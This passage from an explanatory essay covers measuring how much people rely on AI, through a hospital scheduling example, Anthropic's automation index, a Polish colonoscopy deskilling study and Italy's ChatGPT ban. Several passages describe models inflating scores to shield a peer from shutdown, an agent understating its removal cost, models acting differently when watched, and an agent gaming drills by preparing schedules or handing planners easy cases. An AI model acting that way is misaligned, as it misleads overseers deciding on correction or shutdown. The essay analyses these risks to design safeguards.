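The third check shows that there is an error, but not whether the model misreported or was mistaken. The other two can catch a false report but can't prove that a model is sincere, because a model that consistently misreports would give the same results as a mistaken one. The second team calls for interpretability work, which studies what happens inside a model, to find the mechanism. This work might one day show whether the model had represented the lower figure all along.

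A hospital would treat a false belief differently from a false report. Better records of how the planners perform alone would correct a false belief but not a false report, because in that case the model already has a better figure than the one it gives.

False beliefs are also much more likely in the hospital than in the experiment. The assessors had a benchmark or guidelines to work from, and the researchers knew the right mark. No one in the hospital has seen the 60, so a model can distort its answer much further before anyone can tell it is wrong.

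### Which way a protective model would lean

In the marking tasks, a model protected its peer by giving a number that was too high. When an agent estimates its own removal cost, whether an overestimate or an underestimate protects it depends on what the managers do with the answer.

Suppose an agent provides its operators with 130 units of value a week, and the planners alone would provide 60, so the removal cost is 70. The operators then find a fault in the agent that does 90 units of harm a week. This reduces the agent's value to 40, which is less than the planners would provide alone, so the operators should remove it. If a second model that favoured the agent told them the removal cost was 100, they would expect only 30 units from the planners and keep the agent.

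An agent that is penalized for its removal cost, and reports that cost itself, gains by understating it rather than inflating it. At a penalty weight of 0.4, the agent saves 16 points a week by reporting 30 instead of 70. The false report also misleads the managers. If they found a fault that did 50 units of harm, they would switch the agent off and expect the planners to handle 100. The planners would handle only 60, while keeping the faulty agent would have been worth 80.

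The managers could use one reported figure for both purposes, so that an agent that understated its removal cost would also be easier to shut down. That would discourage understatement by an agent that expected a fault to be discovered, but not by one that expected to run without trouble. It would not affect a second model, which faces no penalty for the figures it gives.

The experiment doesn't show how strong either influence would be, because the models were scoring finished work, not predicting a world without the peer as part of a plan, and no penalty applied to dependence. But they inflated scores without being offered anything for it, so a designer can't assume that a model with no stake in the penalty will report accurately.

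The purpose of the question is also harder to hide. A company can leave the shutdown threshold out of the file its assessor reads, but it can't ask for a removal cost without mentioning removal. The managers could instead ask about the parts of the estimate, such as how many of next month's schedules each planner could draw up and how long each would take, and calculate the total themselves. The model might still guess the purpose, but to inflate the total it would have to distort many small answers that a planner could check, rather than one large answer that nobody could check.

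The managers could also ask a model that comes from another developer and has no history on the wards. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family than for others, though their test was not about shutdown scores. The outside model would know less about the hospital, so the managers would accept more honest mistakes in return for less favouritism.

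Anyone who asks a model for a score should also let it decline, because a manager who gets a refusal knows that she has no estimate, which is better than believing an inflated score of 95. Refusals do have drawbacks. Claude Haiku 4.5's were inconvenient for anyone who needed a score, and a model that argues against a shutdown is not a neutral adviser.

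## Reliance rated by an AI, and reliance measured by taking the AI away

A model's estimate of what people would lose without an AI system is a forecast that nobody can check while the system is running. It is easier to measure how much of the work the system does now, because that work leaves records. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this for its own research in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes.

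### Anthropic's Automation Index

The first measurement, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, rates tasks on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), AI at AL3 ("collaborates") does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 ("leads") it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution on its own.

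Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so Claude was collaborating on at least another 64 per cent. None of the measured work reached AL5.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledges that AI developers have no standard method for this kind of measurement and that having AI evaluate work that AI produced is risky.

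There is no evidence that Claude skewed the ratings. Anthropic presents them as information for the public, while the scores in the peer-preservation experiments determined whether a model would be shut down. Ordinary mistakes are a more likely problem. An engineer might write "Claude fixed the data loader" and leave out the afternoon she spent correcting its first three attempts. Another might use Claude all day and never mention it.

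To check for such mistakes, the people who did the tasks could rate a random sample of them before seeing the model's ratings. If the same model rated both months, a constant bias would distort the 26 per cent figure more than the trend. A bias of a few points couldn't account for a rise from under 1 per cent to 26.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. The public may still not see the evidence, though. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an evaluation organisation, could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

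### Why a share of the work is not a removal cost

Even a perfectly accurate index would not show what people would lose without the AI. The hospital's agent does 100 per cent of the scheduling both in its first week and a year later. But its removal cost rises from 30 units to 70 over that year, as the planners fall out of practice.

The share can also rise while the removal cost stays the same. If the agent started writing a weekly report that nobody reads, it would do more of the hospital's work, but nobody would miss the report. Anthropic's 26 per cent could likewise be tasks that its staff could take back tomorrow, or tasks that nobody there has ever done by hand.

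The levels give a hint about where people may be losing practice. Someone who directs Claude closely at AL3 still makes many of the technical decisions, while at AL4 she writes a prompt and supervises the output. So when a task moves from AL3 to AL4, the company has more reason to check whether its staff could still do it without Claude.

The index doesn't cover how much oversight of the agents depends on automation. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. If the agents kept running without that further review, people would have 2,000 times as many transcripts to read.

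*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures, including the share of R&D spending that goes to capital. This share would rise if a laboratory shifted money from people to machines. But it doesn't measure removal cost either, because a laboratory could double its computing budget without its researchers losing any knowledge or skills.

METR's assessment comes closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

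Suppose the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2. If AI accounts for more than half of the difference, the pace without its extra help would be below 1.5. The pace of 2 corresponds to the hospital's 130 units with the agent, and the pace below 1.5 corresponds to the 100 units it would handle if it had never deployed one. The assessment has no counterpart to the 60 units. If Anthropic's researchers are out of practice, removing their AI tools could leave them slower than they were before, and comparing two periods in which they had those tools would not reveal this.

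### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

A study of Polish doctors has all three figures. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen.

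Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well doctors did without this software once they had started using it regularly. Four Polish centres had introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, it switched on and off automatically depending on the date of the examination, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients.

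The study compared unaided examinations from about three months before the change with unaided examinations from about three months after it. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). After it arrived, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, they found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3 per cent).

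| Situation | Hospital, units a week | Polish centres, detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI in use | 130 | 25.3% |
| AI taken away | 60 | 22.4% |
| AI never introduced | 100 | 28.4% (the months before) |

The removal cost is the difference in detection between aided and unaided examinations in the later months, 25.3 − 22.4 = 2.9 points. The lost fallback is the fall in unaided detection, 28.4 − 22.4 = 6.0 points. That leaves a forgone benefit of 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 points, so on these figures detection was lower with the software than it had been before the centres bought it.

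A manager who saw only the later months would think the software was adding about 3 points. Comparing aided with unaided work isolates the forgone benefit only while the doctors have lost no skill, as on the first day of a trial. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that lost skill has affected earlier research. They cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which the software raised detection by 8.1 points. If the doctors in the unaided groups had already grown used to the software, part of that difference may have come from their own decline.

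The study gives reasonable evidence that unaided detection fell, but only weak evidence that the software left patients worse off overall. By a standard calculation from the published counts, the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.5 to 7.5 points for the removal cost and from −7.5 to 1.4 points for the forgone benefit, so either could be zero.

### Whether the software caused the fall

Every centre had the software during the later months, so the earlier months have to serve as the estimate of what would have happened without it. But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out.

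The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma without the software were 31 per cent lower than before. They couldn't adjust for workload in the same way, and they didn't know why 40 per cent of the later patients and 35 per cent of the earlier ones had come for an examination.

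The fall varied widely among doctors and centres. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change small enough to be chance. The women performed about a quarter of the unaided examinations, but their results account for about four points of the six-point fall. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. A group whose initial rate is unusually high partly through luck tends to drop back later anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the pattern among the centres.

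Even if the software was responsible for the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on such software become less motivated and less focused without it. They also argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain the fall, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. That argument also counts against a loss of skill. If the doctors were merely paying less attention on days without the software, they might recover soon after a centre gave it up for good, whereas planners who had forgotten how to draw up a schedule would need much longer.

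The harm to patients is uncertain too. Doctors found roughly six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per hundred unaided examinations both before and after the change. But these are rare enough that the study could have missed a substantial fall in detection.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with computer-aided detection.

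Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without the software in a random order. The order would matter because a doctor who started with the software might still be out of practice in the period without it. A trial could instead randomly choose which centres get the software first, and compare unaided examinations at both groups of centres in the same months. The suspension of a national screening programme would then affect both groups alike.

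### Italy without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the chatbot there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) used hourly data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries.

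The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT rather than learning to manage without it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky got a different result in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), using daily data on more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Researchers studying the same ban can therefore estimate a large loss from removing the AI, or a gain, depending on whose output they measure and how.

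Both papers compare people who lost ChatGPT with people who kept it, so they estimate a removal cost. To measure the lost fallback, meaning any decline in the Italians' ability to work without ChatGPT, the papers would have needed to compare their output during the ban with their output before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That decline may have been small, since the programmers had had access to ChatGPT for only four months.

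### How long to leave the system off

The hospital can choose when and how to take its agent away, so a planned drill could avoid some of these problems. But a short drill may miss most of the loss if the agent draws up schedules in advance, because the planners can follow them for a while after it stops. Suppose the hospital handles 115 units in the first week without the agent, 75 in the second and 60 in the third. A one-week drill would put the removal cost at 15 and a three-week average would put it at 47, while the third week alone shows the full 70.

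The drill can also overstate reliance on the agent. The first days may be chaotic because nobody can find the old forms, and service may improve once someone does. The managers should therefore record each week separately and continue until the figures settle. They should also count the work that people put off, because staff who know that the agent will be back on Monday may leave the hardest cases for it. This makes the drill look less disruptive than it was and the following week look busier.

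A single drill, however long, measures only the skills people have at the time. Planners who can handle 95 units after three months may manage only 60 after a year. The hospital needs repeated drills and a record of what the planners could do before the agent arrived. The Polish centres had their baseline of 28.4 per cent only because they had recorded examination results before they introduced the software.

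### Substitutes and preparation

If the planners paste their ward lists into a chatbot on their phones during the drill, the hospital might handle 110 units. The removal cost would then appear to be 20, while the joint removal cost of the agent and the chatbot would still be 70. The Italian programmers had the same option, since other chatbots remained available. Anthropic would face this problem too if it switched off only its most-used platform for agents.

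A drill that tests people's own abilities has to exclude anything that could replace the agent's work, including standby systems and schedules prepared in advance. The managers can't block every phone, but they can ask the planners afterwards what they used, and promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering honestly. If most of the planners used another chatbot, the managers will know to exclude it from the next drill.

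If the scheduling agent knows when it will be switched off, it can prepare. It might move difficult operations to the week before, or give the planners a few days of practice just before the date and none for the rest of the year. Some language models have already behaved differently when told that people were watching. Such preparation was not a concern with the Polish software, which only marked growths on a screen, but a scheduling agent plans weeks ahead and can read the hospital's calendar.

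The fixed calendar keeps the agent from cancelling drills, but it also lets the agent know when they will happen. The managers could instead draw the dates at random, using dice or another method the agent can't observe, and tell the staff on paper shortly before each drill. The agent could then prepare only by being ready for a drill in any week. If it does that by keeping the planners in practice all year, the drill has helped before it starts. If it keeps a month of finished schedules in reserve, the managers will have to exclude those schedules from the drill.

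Even if the drills start on random dates, the agent can leave the planners an unusually easy set of cases once it knows that one is about to begin. The managers should check whether the cases are as hard as those in ordinary weeks, and people should count the results from records that the agent can't edit.

### Keeping the cost down

The managers could limit the harm a drill does to patients by removing the agent from a random tenth of the wards at a time and comparing them with the rest. But a ward without the agent might borrow beds or staff from wards that still had it, and so cope better than it would if the whole hospital lost the agent. An occasional larger drill would show how much difference this makes. Someone must also have the authority to end a drill if patients are in danger, and the managers should record when and why this happens, since the worst weeks would otherwise be missing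 from the results.

Small drills may also miss a real loss. Researchers would need about 820 unaided examinations before the software arrives and another 820 afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of spotting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The Polish study had 795 and 648. For a fall half as large, researchers would need about 3,400 each time. A drill that finds no significant loss in a few dozen cases is therefore no evidence that people have kept their skills.

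Relying on volunteers would make the results even less reliable, because the people who depend most on the system have the most reason not to take part. A drill should therefore cover everyone on the wards chosen for it.

AI research is harder to test than colonoscopy because researchers seldom do the same task hundreds of times. A laboratory would have to find comparable tasks, perhaps using the Automation Index, assign some at random to people working without AI, and measure how long they took and how good the results were. Claude began leading nearly all of its present share of the work only after February 2026, so some of the people who recently did those tasks, or directed Claude closely through them, probably still work at Anthropic. The company may also have records of how long the tasks used to take. If it waits a few years to run its first drill, it may no longer have those people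 or records.
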